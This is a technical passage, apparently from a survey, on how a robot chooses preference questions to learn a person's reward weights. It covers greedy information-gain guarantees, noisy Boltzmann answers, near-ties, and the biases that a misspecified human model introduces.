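Even with a pool, the robot only estimates each question's gain, by averaging over weights drawn from its current belief. Golovin and Krause also show that if each chosen question's gain is within ε of the best available, the fixed-budget bound falls by at most ε per question asked. With 20 questions and ε = 0.01, on a scale where the total is 1, a guarantee of 63 per cent of the best plan's value falls by at most 0.2.

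They note that more draws can make ε arbitrarily small, provided that the robot can sample efficiently. This is difficult for information gain because it is often a small difference between two large numbers. Late in a session, a good question might have an answer uncertainty of 1 bit, of which 0.96 bits are the person's own uncertainty, leaving a gain of 0.04 bits. An error of 0.02 bits in estimating the person's uncertainty would be half the gain.

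Picking the highest of many estimates adds a bias, because the robot has probably overestimated the winning question's gain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, shows how many draws would rule out a serious mistake. For 20 rounds with a pool of 500,000 questions, about 100,000 independent draws per round would keep the estimated gains of all the near-even questions within roughly 0.01 bits of their true values, with 95 per cent confidence. Scoring the whole pool once would then take around 250 billion basic operations for five features, which is feasible on modern hardware. However, the draws usually aren't independent. Bıyık and colleagues use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which produces each draw by modifying the last one, and their truncated choice formula adds a further error.

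### Why more questions can be better

So far, having more questions to choose from has only weakened the guarantees. But in practice it tends to make learning easier, and some theory explains why.

*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) treats a person's taste as a point w in a space of items and assumes the person prefers items closer to w. Asking the person to compare two items, such as foods, reveals, with some noise, which side of a flat boundary w is on. The paper treats w as continuous from the start and never uses p_min.

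The theory rests on the fact that a two-way answer carries at most 1 bit. If w is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, then after i questions the average squared error of any strategy is at least

d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

Reducing this limit a hundredfold takes about 3.3 questions per dimension, or 17 for five dimensions and 33 for ten.

Canal and colleagues then analyse a strategy that constructs its own questions. It picks the direction in which the belief is most spread out and places the boundary so that both answers are equally likely. Let ε be the target for the volume of the belief, expressed as an average squared width. Ignoring constants, the expected number of questions is at most

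d log(1/ε) + d² log(1/ε) / (εk²)

where k measures how reliably people answer. Every strategy needs at least the first term. Without noise the second term vanishes, and this simple strategy is as good as any other up to a constant factor, however finely it has to locate w. This is much better than the grid bound, whose factor grows with every decimal place.

With noise, the second term soon takes over. Halving ε more than doubles it, and Canal and colleagues suspect that their lower bound is too optimistic because it ignores noise. A small volume also doesn't guarantee a small error, since a belief can be very narrow in one direction and wide in another. And the result doesn't transfer directly to reward weights. In the food model the boundary can go anywhere, but for a linear reward it has to pass through w = 0, so the robot can't choose the direction and the split independently. (An even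 split is still always available when the robot can construct its options freely, as Pallone and colleagues' result requires.)

The experiments used a pool of 10,000 foods, which allows about 50 million comparisons, and the system scored a random subset of these for each question. Across 80 questions to simulated people, the strategy did about as well as maximising information gain and clearly better than random questions. A version that needs less computation, which places the boundary through the average of the belief, performed similarly. For 1,000 draws, 500,000 pairs and five dimensions, it needs roughly 12.5 million operations per question instead of 2.5 billion.

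### How well gradient search does

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) also provides direct evidence about how good a question gradient search finds. Its method chooses questions for a recommender system by how much the answer is expected to improve the final recommendation. The method lets the items in a question vary continuously, as if any combination of attributes existed, and improves these imaginary items by gradient ascent. It then replaces them with real items, using the one it would recommend after each possible answer. Because the problem has many local optima, the researchers ran the search from ten starting points.

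With 5,000 artificial items, they could check every pair. The best first question had an average value of 3.361, and their main gradient method found one with a value of 3.266, 97 per cent of the best. If the search did that well at every step, and the measure were adaptive submodular, the guarantee would fall only from 63 to 62 per cent.

But the 97 per cent was measured for the first question on one kind of problem, and there is no guarantee that it holds for the next. On a set of 200,000 books with 50 attributes, the gradient methods found first questions worth about 0.076, while simpler methods found ones worth 0.089. The gradient methods thus reached 85 per cent of the best known value, and the true best could be higher. Choosing the starting points differently made gradient search competitive again, which suggests that it had been getting stuck.

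The main advantage is speed. With a million books, the main method took about 3 seconds per question and a simpler variant about 1 second. Exhaustive search took more than a day with only 1,682 films.

A perfect search didn't give the best results either. On the film data, exhaustive search reduced the loss from bad recommendations most over the first two questions, but needed six to cut it to a tenth of its starting value. A rule that drew two possible users at random and compared their favourite films needed only five. So some of the shortfall comes from greedy selection itself, and a better α would not remove it.

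### What would certify the search

To certify a value of α, the robot needs a lower bound on the gain of the question it found and an upper bound on the gain of every question it could have asked. For volume removal under the Boltzmann model, these bounds are easy to find but useless, because comparing two copies of the same route achieves the maximum gain. Finding them for information gain is harder but possible.

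The lower limit can be computed from fresh draws that were not used to choose the question, which removes the bias from picking the highest estimate. Only one question needs checking, so about 1,500 independent draws per round are enough to estimate the gain of a near-even question to within about 0.06 bits over a session of 20.

The simplest upper limit is 1 bit. A question that gains g bits then has α of at most 1/g, no matter how the robot found it or how many alternatives exist. Canal and colleagues' cheaper strategy even comes with a formula for g. Let s be the standard deviation, over the robot's belief, of β times the reward difference between the two options. If the boundary passes through the average weights and the belief has a single-peaked shape called log-concave, then

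g ≥ H(1/e − ln 2/s) − 4.75/s

where H is again the entropy of a biased coin. The Boltzmann model with a uniform prior over the unit ball always produces such a belief. The formula also works for linear rewards, because a boundary can pass through both zero and the average weights.

| Spread s | Guaranteed gain (bits) | Certified α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
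| 5 | none | none |

As the robot learns, s shrinks and this certificate stops being useful, partly because 1 bit is far too generous a limit for someone who finds every remaining choice difficult. The Boltzmann model implies a tighter limit of s²/(8 ln 2) bits, or about 0.18s², on the gain from any two-way question. In the example with two candidates that favour opposite routes by one unit of reward, s = 1 at β = 1, so the limit is 0.18 bits, and the actual gain is 0.16. If no available question has a larger spread, the search is certified with α = 1.13. To use this limit, the robot needs the largest distance in features between any two feasible trajectories, which is usually much easier to work out than the best question.

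A certified α guarantees only that each question was nearly the best available when the robot asked it. Extending this guarantee to the whole session normally requires adaptive submodularity, which information gain lacks. The limit of 1 bit per question avoids this problem because it applies to every question in every plan. If each question gains at least 0.68 bits, the robot collects at least 68 per cent of the information that any plan with the same number of questions could, even one that chooses from infinitely many questions about infinitely many reward functions.

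## Noisy choices and questions that gain value after an answer

An unexpected answer can raise the information gain of the next question, which violates adaptive submodularity. This can happen even when people never make mistakes, but in that case greedy information gain still has a guarantee from a different argument, which fails when answers are noisy.

### A surprising answer

Suppose the robot has two candidates for the person's reward weights, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It has only one question, which it can repeat any number of times. The two candidates favour opposite options by ln 9, or about 2.2 units of reward. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives an error rate of exactly 10 per cent.

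| Answers so far | Chance of this | Belief | Gain from asking next (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.21 |
| One expected answer | 82% | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.03 |
| One surprising answer | 18% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.53 |

The surprising answer exactly cancels the prior, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, and asking the same question again then has an expected information gain two and a half times as large as before. Averaged over both possible answers, the gain still falls from 0.21 to 0.12 bits, so the theorem holds for lists of questions fixed in advance.

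The rise does no harm here because there is only one question to ask, so greedy selection is the best plan. But the proof of the greedy guarantee no longer works, and in other problems a better plan may exist.

Measuring progress by correct decisions can make things worse. Suppose the robot has to guess which candidate is right and would currently be wrong 10 per cent of the time. One answer can't reduce that error, because even a surprising answer only leaves the robot at even odds. Two answers would cut the error to 2.8 per cent, since two surprises in a row would change its guess. A robot that greedily minimises its chance of error therefore gives the question a value of zero and has no reason to ask it. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, show that this rule can do arbitrarily badly when questions are worth more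 together than separately.

*Weak Adaptive Submodularity and Group-Based Active Diagnosis with Applications to State Estimation* (Yong, Gao and Ozay, 2017) extends the theorem to cases where gains can rise by a limited amount. It proves that if no question's gain ever grows by more than a factor ζ, then l greedy questions achieve at least 1 − exp(−l/(ζk)) of what the best k-question plan achieves. The rise from 0.21 to 0.53 bits means that ζ is at least 2.5, which lowers the guarantee when l = k from 63 per cent to at most 33 per cent. But ζ has to bound the growth after every possible history of questions and answers. After one expected answer the gain is 0.03 bits, and two surprising answers then raise it to 0.53, a factor of about 18. This reduces the guarantee to under 6 per cent, and each additional expected answer makes the required ζ roughly nine times larger.

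Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, consider this definition inadequate and propose a more forgiving one. They compare what a whole plan gains with what its questions would gain if the robot asked each of them immediately, weighting each question by the chance that the plan reaches it. If the second total is always at least γ times the first, the guarantee is 1 − exp(−γl/k). This doesn't help much in the example, because a plan can stop as soon as expected answers outnumber surprising ones, saving most of its questions for the rare cases where they have become valuable. For a session of 20 questions, γ is therefore at most about 0.07, so the guarantee is at most 7 per cent, even though the greedy rule is optimal here.

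### Why error-free answers are easier

Information gain is not adaptive submodular even when the person never makes mistakes. With three candidates of probability 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a question that separates the second candidate from the other two is worth 0.47 bits. If an earlier answer has ruled out the first candidate, the same question is worth 1 bit.

It still has a guarantee because, when questions have two possible answers and equal cost and are answered without error, it chooses the same questions as halving, the greedy rule that removes as much prior mass as possible.

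When the chooser is Boltzmann-noisy, the halving rule becomes volume removal. The greedy guarantee still holds for volume removal, but it doesn't carry over to information gain because the two rules no longer select the same questions.

### Treating each pattern of errors as a hypothesis

One way to recover a guarantee is to turn the noisy problem into an error-free one. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, by Golovin, Krause and Ray, starts with the case where exactly one of N answers will be wrong, but nobody knows which. It replaces each hypothesis with N copies, one for each answer that could be wrong. Each copy predicts every answer with certainty, so answers can again eliminate copies. The robot only has to work out which hypothesis the true copy belongs to.

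Halving can be very inefficient at this because it chooses questions to identify the exact copy. In Golovin, Krause and Ray's counterexample, n − 1 of n equally likely copies belong to one hypothesis and the last belongs to another. Each question asks whether one particular copy is the true one, so asking about the last copy identifies the correct hypothesis immediately. But halving gives all n questions the same score, and if it leaves the last copy until the end, it needs about n/2 questions on average. With 100 copies, that is about 50 questions instead of one.

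The obvious remedy is to maximise information about the hypothesis and ignore the copies. This solves the 100-copy problem but fails badly on another. A version of their counterexample for preference queries has 1,024 possible reward functions, each labelled with ten binary digits, and an even chance that the person has mixed up the "better" and "worse" buttons. The robot can ask three kinds of question:

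- Ten questions each reveal one digit of the label, but the answer is reversed if the person has mixed up the buttons.
- A check question has an obvious right answer, so it reveals whether the person has mixed up the buttons.
- Another 1,024 questions each test whether one particular reward function is the right one, and the buttons don't affect them.

The best approach is to ask the check question and then the ten digit questions, for a total of 11. None of these questions gives any information about the reward function by itself, so a robot that greedily maximises information about it will instead test the functions one at a time, which takes about 512 questions on average. In general, this rule can require on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the optimum, where n is the number of copies. Greedily reducing the chance of a wrong decision fails in the same way.

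A robot that also counted information about the buttons would do well here, because the check question would then be worth a full bit. But with error-free copies, that rule is the same as halving, which fails on the 100-copy problem.

The plain Boltzmann model avoids this problem if the goal is to learn w itself, because the answers are independent once w is known. The problem returns if the goal is only to learn which route is best. Different weights can share the same best route, and two answers can both depend on which of these weights is w, so the answers may be useful together even if neither is useful alone. Choosing questions greedily to find the right behaviour, as several researchers recommend, therefore carries a risk that choosing them greedily to learn the weights does not.

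### Edge cutting

Golovin, Krause and Ray solve this by drawing an edge between every two copies that belong to different hypotheses. They weight each edge by the product of the two copies' probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it eliminates the copy at either end. The robot chooses the question expected to cut the most weight, and stops when no edges are left.

This works on both counterexamples. In the 100-copy problem, asking about the last copy cuts all 99 edges whatever the answer, while any other question cuts about two on average. In the button problem, the check question cuts three-quarters of the edges, while a question that tests a single reward function cuts about 0.3 per cent.

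The weight of the cut edges is adaptive submodular. Golovin, Krause and Ray therefore give the bound

expected cost of edge cutting ≤ (2 ln(1/p_min) + 1) × expected cost of the best plan

where p_min is now the probability of the least likely copy. They derived it from the cost theorem whose proof later turned out to contain an error. The replacement theorem from Al-Thani and colleagues gives a factor of 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)) instead.

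Neither factor is much use for preference queries. If there are 100 questions and each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, every candidate for w has 2¹⁰⁰ copies, one for each pattern of errors. The least likely pattern, in which all 100 answers are wrong, has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so ln(1/p_min) is more than 230 even before counting the prior over w, and the original factor is more than 460. Asking all 100 questions costs at most 100 times the optimum, so the bound rules out nothing. When all questions cost the same, the factor can be reduced to the order of the logarithm of the number of hypotheses plus the logarithm of the number of error patterns. The error patterns alone then contribute 69, before any constants, or about 350,000 for a pool of 500,000 questions.

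The stopping rule is also too strict. Since even the full list of answers may not identify w, Golovin, Krause and Ray require the robot to reach the decision it would make after hearing every answer. If the robot has 100 copies of the question, each with a 10 per cent error rate, and starts at even odds, three matching answers bring the odds to 729 to 1. But it must hear at least 50 answers before it can be certain which option all 100 would favour. The theorem compares edge cutting with the best plan that meets this same unnecessarily strict rule.

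They also propose EffECXtive, a faster approximation for practical use. It scores a question by how much the answer is expected to reduce the chance that two hypotheses drawn from the robot's current belief will differ. In the two-candidate example, this score rises from 0.07 to 0.32 after the surprising answer, so the score isn't adaptive submodular either. EffECXtive still did well in simulations where the task was to find out which of four economic theories a person follows by asking them to choose between lotteries. The simulated people answered according to the Boltzmann model. EffECXtive beat information gain, which beat random questions, while halving did significantly worse than random. When the parameters of the theories were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive.

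### Shrinking edges instead of cutting them

Chen and colleagues avoid the enormous list of error patterns by having each answer reduce the weights of edges instead of cutting them. The natural way to do this is to multiply the probability at each end of an edge by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis. Like volume removal, this can favor a question whose answer is uninformative. In their example, three hypotheses have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first two call for the same decision. The total edge weight is 0.24. A question whose answer is a coin toss removes 0.18 of it, while an error-free question that identifies the first hypothesis removes only 0.112 on average.

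Chen and colleagues correct this by dividing each answer's probability by that of the most likely answer under the same hypothesis. A hypothesis then loses weight only if a different answer was more likely under it. For a two-way Boltzmann choice, the factor is min(1, exp(d)), the same truncated formula that Sadigh used to speed up sampling. Chen and colleagues also subtract an offset so that every uninformative question scores zero. They choose questions with the corrected factor but update the belief with the true probabilities, which avoids the distortion that builds up in Sadigh's version.

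Their theorem says that the number of questions needed to bring the error below δ is at most of the order

(k/c) × (ln(kn/δ) × ln(n/δ))²

Here n is the number of hypotheses, k is the most questions the best plan could need to reach a somewhat lower error, and c falls as the noise rises. With k = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to more than 146,000 questions before dividing by c. The theorem also assumes that a question's error rate is the same under every hypothesis. Boltzmann choosers violate this assumption, because someone who strongly prefers one route makes fewer errors than someone who finds the two routes about equally good.

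*Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Gan, Jia and Li, 2021) gives greedy algorithms that identify the right hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ. The distribution of answers can vary with both the question and the hypothesis, as long as the system knows it. The approximation factors are logarithmic in the number of hypotheses and do not depend on the number of questions. Noise alone therefore doesn't rule out a useful guarantee for greedy selection. But this guarantee requires a finite list of hypotheses, and it applies to these specially designed algorithms, not to greedy information gain.

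### How well the answers separate people

The bound in *Sequential Information Maximization* applies to ordinary greedy information gain. It allows persistent noise, where repeating a question produces the same wrong answer. The answers must be independent given the target the robot is learning, which is true of Boltzmann choices if the target is w. The noisy answers must also distinguish the hypotheses well enough, a condition called separability.

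Near-ties make this condition hard to meet. Consider two people who prefer opposite options, each by a margin of d. With β = 1, the difference between their chances of picking option A is

1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) − 1/(1 + eᵈ) = tanh(d/2)

This is 0.8 for d = ln 9, 0.46 for d = 1 and 0.05 for d = 0.1. As d approaches zero, the two people's answers become impossible to tell apart, so any reasonable measure of separability must approach zero too.

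With continuous weights, any question that divides the belief has candidates on both sides of the boundary that are arbitrarily close to a tie. A separability parameter that has to hold for all of them is therefore zero. On a finite grid it can be positive, but it depends on the smallest margin among all the candidates and shrinks as the grid gets finer. A guarantee that needs a positive lower limit on separability therefore can't cover the usual model of reward learning.

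Greedy information gain may still perform well. The candidates near the boundary may hold only a tiny share of the belief, and a worst-case parameter doesn't account for how small that share is. Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, study the related problem of choosing which measurement to take next. They note that the proof needs specific assumptions about the data but find that greedy selection does well on many real datasets.

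A different way to explain this success is to look at the questions that are actually available. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, assume that at every step there is a question whose predicted answer is within ω of even odds. If errors occur at a fixed rate ε, greedy information gain needs on average at most

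H(Y) / [H(½ + ω) − H(ε)]

questions, where H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about the target and the other two terms are entropies of biased coins. Without noise, the bound is impressively tight. To identify one of 200 bird species from yes-or-no questions about its appearance, greedy selection needed 7.7 questions on average. This bound allowed 8.9, while an older bound based on ln(1/p_min) allowed 162.

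Noise limits how certain the robot can become under this assumption. With eight equally likely candidates and 10 per cent errors, ω = 0.1 gives a bound of six questions, but the robot can't get beyond 94 per cent confidence while such questions remain. With ω = 0.3 the figures are 12 questions and 98 per cent, and with ω = 0.39 they are 97 questions and 99.9 per cent. As the robot grows more confident, it can predict every answer except the errors, so it learns less from each question.

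Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that real noise often depends on the target, but a weaker form of their argument extends to Boltzmann choices. If every question the robot asks before stopping gains at least g bits, the average number of questions is at most H(Y)/g, because the total information gained can't exceed, on average, the robot's initial uncertainty, H(Y). Near-ties then affect the bound only if they are the best questions left.

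### Two kinds of near-tie

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should ask about near-ties. Bıyık and colleagues favour questions that people can answer easily. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) likewise criticises volume removal for showing people almost indistinguishable trajectories. But in the earlier example with two features, Zhao and Jun's design devoted 88 per cent of its questions to the comparison that was closer to a tie.

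Two options might tie because they are nearly identical, or because they are very different but their advantages cancel out. Separating these cases resolves much of the disagreement. The Fisher information of a logistic choice is μ(1 − μ) x xᵀ, where μ is the choice probability and x is the difference in features between the options. The factor μ(1 − μ) is largest at a tie, but x xᵀ grows with the square of the size of x, so a tie between very different options is much more informative than a tie between nearly identical ones.

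Once the robot's belief is fairly narrow, information gain follows the same pattern:

information gain ≈ μ(1 − μ) × (variance of x·w) / (2 ln 2) bits

Suppose the person gives speed a weight of 1 and distance from people a weight of 2, with β = 1, and the robot's estimate of each weight has a standard deviation of 0.05.

| How route A differs from route B | Reward margin | Chance of picking the better route | Information gain (bits) |
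| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 faster, 0.05 closer to people | 0 | tie | 0.000006 |
| 4 faster, 2 closer to people | 0 | tie | 0.009 |
| 4 faster, 2 farther from people | 8 | 99.97% | 0.00001 |

The tie between very different routes is about 1,600 times as informative as the tie between near-copies, and over 700 times as informative as the easy question. The person has to weigh speed against distance to answer it, and small changes in the weights would noticeably change the answer.

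Bıyık and colleagues' plate-reaching example fits this account. Suppose a person's reward falls by one unit for every metre per second away from their ideal speed, with β = 1 and all ideals from 0 to 10 equally likely. Choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second gives 0.007 bits of information, while choosing between 2 and 8 gives 0.76. Both questions are perfect ties for someone whose ideal is exactly 5, so selecting for information gain avoids questions that would be close for everyone, but not every question that would be a tie for someone.

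Zhao and Jun's methods don't favor near-copies either. In their two-feature problem, the person has a weight of 0.5 on distance, and the close call is between routes that differ by one unit of distance. If we add a question about two routes that differ by only a twentieth of a unit, the preferred route depends on the sign of the same weight, so knowing the preference in one question is enough to know it in the other. But an answer to the original question carries about 380 times as much information, so the best design would ask the original. Their greedy rule would also choose it, because the rule scores questions by the width of the interval minus the estimated margin, and both are 20 times smaller for the near-copies.

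Some disagreement remains about close calls between options that do differ. Zhao and Jun need to determine the better option in every pair, however close. If the robot only has to choose a good route, confusing two routes of almost equal value does almost no harm. The same is largely true of a language model choosing between two responses of almost equal reward. Zhao and Jun's approach makes more sense when the answers also determine a weight that matters for other pairs, as in the two-feature problem.

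Very easy questions have the opposite weakness. With a reward margin of 8, μ(1 − μ) is about 1/3,000, and many guarantees for learning from comparisons get worse in proportion to its inverse. Ben Yahmed (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, proves a bound on lost reward that avoids this dependence and doesn't require a linear reward, and concludes that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. This is plausible, because a system that is doing well mostly compares good options with each other, where the margins are small and the answers are informative.

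When the robot can control how far apart two options are, there is also a best level of difficulty. If the weight on speed is 1 and two routes differ only in speed, the Fisher information about that weight is 0.20 when the routes differ by one unit, 0.44 at 2.4 units and 0.02 at eight. The best difference is 2.4 units, where the person picks the route they prefer about 92 per cent of the time.

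## When the model of the person is wrong

The advice to ask questions that people answer correctly about 92 per cent of the time assumes that their answers follow the Boltzmann model. Nearly all the guarantees so far depend on a similar assumption. The robot predicts the answers with its own model of the person, and the theorems use the same predictions to compare greedy selection with the best plan. If the model is wrong, greedy selection may be close to the best plan only for a person who answers as the model predicts.

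Ellis and colleagues assume that some candidate reward predicts nearly the same answers as the true one, and they call this assumption mild. It holds by construction for simulated people who follow the robot's choice model. But real people get distracted, care about things the robot can't measure and disagree with one another.

### The questions change the answer

Let P(a | q) be the true probability that the person gives answer a to question q, P_w(a | q) the probability according to the model with weights w, and ρ(q) the share of questions that are q. As answers accumulate, the robot's belief settles on the w that minimises

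Σ ρ(q) × KL(q, w), where KL(q, w) = Σ P(a | q) × ln[P(a | q) / P_w(a | q)]

The outer sum runs over questions and the inner one over answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the answer probabilities exactly and positive otherwise.

If the model is right, the true weights make every term zero, so the shares ρ don't affect where the belief ends up. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) proves that the divergence averaged over all pairs is zero only when every difference in reward is correct. (The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann model with two options.) If no w fits every question, ρ determines which questions the robot fits best.

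Suppose the reward has one feature with a true weight of 2, and β = 1. On 10 per cent of questions the person isn't paying attention and flips a coin, but the robot's model leaves this out. When the options differ by x units, the person picks the better one with probability

0.9 / (1 + exp(−2x)) + 0.05

For x = 3, the person is right 94.8 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann chooser with a weight of 2 would be right 99.8 per cent of the time, so the robot infers a weaker preference. The weight that matches 94.8 per cent is ln(0.948/0.052)/3, or about 0.97. For x = 0.5, the person is right 70.8 per cent of the time, and the matching weight is 1.77.

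| Questions asked | Weight learned (true weight 2) |
| --- | --- |
| All differ by 0.5 | 1.77 |
| All differ by 3 | 0.97 |
| Half of each | 1.07 |
| 20% differ by 0.5, 80% by 3 | 0.99 |
| Most informative difference for the current estimate | 1.47 |

More data of the same kind doesn't help. After 1,000 answers to questions with a difference of 3, the robot's belief has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the true weight is more than 20 standard deviations from the mean.

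The last row of the table describes a robot that constructs its own questions. It picks a difference equal to 2.4 divided by its current estimate of the weight, which would be the most informative choice if the model were right. Its questions and its estimate influence each other until it settles on differences of about 1.63 and a weight of 1.47. With a different selection rule, it would have learned a different weight from the same person.

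With a single feature, this affects only the robot's estimate of how strongly the person feels, but with two features it can reverse a preference. Suppose the person's weights are 2 for speed and 1.5 for distance from people, and each question varies only one of these features. If the options differ by 3 units in the speed questions and by 0.5 in the distance questions, the robot learns weights of 0.97 for speed and 1.34 for distance. It would then reject a route that is one unit faster but passes one unit closer to people, although the person would take it.

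Golovin and Krause's allowance for inaccurate beliefs helps little here. Even if the only candidates for a single weight are 2 and −2, and the robot has just 20 questions with differences of 3, their factor α is about 3 × 10¹³, which makes the guarantee practically zero.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests the same effect in simulation. It compares answers from a Bradley–Terry model with answers altered so that no such model fits them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting rewards the same. In both cases, the learned rewards moved towards the best-fitting ones as data accumulated. When the model was right, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. With the altered answers, the error started at 10.2 points and stayed higher than when the model was right.

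*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for options that people find almost equally good. It shows that the learned rewards are then approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds of people's choices, with each pair weighted by how often it comes up. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the log-odds of picking the better option are 0.1 for A against B, 0.6 for B against C, but only 0.2 for A against C. If the robot asks about each pair equally often, it ranks B above A. If it asks about A and B more than half the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two pairs, it gets the order right.

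### What the model can get wrong

A wrong rationality coefficient β is often harmless. For a linear reward, the Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the product βw, so a robot that assumes half the true β learns weights twice as large and still ranks every route correctly. But this works only if the weights can grow, and Sadigh's prior limits w to length at most 1. Suppose speed matters four times as much to the person as distance, w has length 1, and the true β is about 4.1. A robot that assumes β = 1 and asks equally often about one unit of each feature will conclude that speed matters only 2.1 times as much.

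**Missing features.** Suppose the person gives speed a weight of 1 and noise a weight of −2, but the robot doesn't measure noise. If the routes it shows get 0.6 units noisier per unit of speed, it learns a speed weight of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, as if the person disliked speed. If they get only 0.3 units noisier per unit of speed, it learns 0.4. In both cases the model predicts the person's answers perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected until the robot moves somewhere with a different relationship between speed and noise.

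A robot can infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like paying more. Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds, and varied both the routes available to the person and the routes the robot thought were available. They ran 24 cases for each of five kinds of error, and measured the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's true options.

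When the best route was available to the person and was on the robot's list of the person's options, the average loss was between −0.04 and 0.04, so the error made little difference on average. When the list included all the person's options but also a better route the person didn't have, the average loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the list had that extra route and left out some of the person's real options. In that case, the person's choice could be the worst route on the list, and the robot would learn the opposite of what the person wanted. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, and the worst single loss was 24.7, so a few very large losses account for most of the average.

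Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the robot knows which options it showed. But the person may look at only one of them and pick it. If the robot randomises the order, the answer is a coin flip, as in the earlier example.

**A robot may treat several people as one.** Suppose 40 per cent of a group have a weight of 3 on some feature and 60 per cent have a weight of −1. A robot that assumes a single person learns a weight of 0.43 from questions whose options differ by 0.5 on that feature, and −0.10 from questions whose options differ by 3. When the difference is small, the answers depend on how strongly people feel. When it is large, almost everyone picks the option they prefer, so the answers mostly reflect how many people prefer each one. Neither weight is wrong as a summary of the group, but the designer may not realise that which one the robot learns depends on the choice of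 questions.

### How much error is too much

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour, usually demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, so they look for the exact conditions under which each model tolerates error.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. The pessimistic one is that, however close the assumed model is to the true one, they can construct a person and a set of demonstrations for which the squared error in the robot's reward estimate is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, so it isn't very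 realistic.

The optimistic result assumes that the log-probability of every choice curves downwards by at least a constant c as the weights vary, under both the true and the assumed model. Then

average squared error in w ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter bound on the error. But the person who flips coins doesn't satisfy the assumption. They pick the worse option at least 5 per cent of the time however large the weight becomes, so the log-probability of that answer levels off. The factor 2/c can also be large. It is at least 90 for a Boltzmann chooser with a weight of 2 and questions with a difference of 3.

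In experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or misunderstood how their actions worked, in three grid worlds and a lunar landing game. They also recorded landings by 10 people, trained a model to imitate them, and gradually blended it into the robot's assumed model. The reward error fell as the assumed model got closer to the real behaviour, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward. This is good evidence that the adversarial case is rare. However, real improvements in modelling may not move the model straight towards the truth, as blending does. The experiments also used demonstrations, which the robot did not select.

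Assuming the wrong model can do more harm than the person's irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that was given the type of bias with one that always assumed a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10. The wrong assumption hurt learning far more than the differences between the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a poor reward because they can't see a better one farther away, and the robot then infers that the poor reward is nearly as good as the better one.

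### Whether choosing questions makes it worse

Active selection uses the model both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers, so a wrong model might do harm at both steps. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on choices between gambles. Each of 200 questions offered a choice between no change and a gamble that could win one amount or lose another. The system assumed that people maximise expected utility, and asked 100 questions chosen either by information gain or at random.

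When the simulated people maximised expected utility, information gain and random selection both eventually predicted choices almost as well as possible, but information gain reached that accuracy faster. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which better describes real choices between gambles, information gain made systematically worse predictions than random selection. Both results are averages over 1,000 simulations. Information gain's disadvantage was generally larger when the errors in the model were larger.

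The comparison favours random selection in one respect, because the random questions came from the same 200 gambles that the test covered. The system therefore learned from them the compromise that suited the test. A robot that learns from randomly generated routes and then has to choose among good ones would not have this advantage.

Some unrepresentative questions can even help. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, compare three functions: the truth f, the best approximation b that the model allows, and the function g that the system has learned. For any input,

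(g − f)² = (b − f)² + (g − b)² + 2(b − f)(g − b)

The last term is negative when the learned function differs from the best approximation in the direction of the truth. Tang and colleagues designed a selection rule that favours questions that are informative, resemble those in the test and are likely to make this term negative. When the model was wrong, the rule's questions led to better predictions than those chosen by information gain or at random on three tasks: fitting a curve, locating a sound source and measuring how a drug leaves the body. In the last two, the rule also chose the least representative questions of any method. None of the tasks involved preferences, and using the rule requires knowing what the test will look like.

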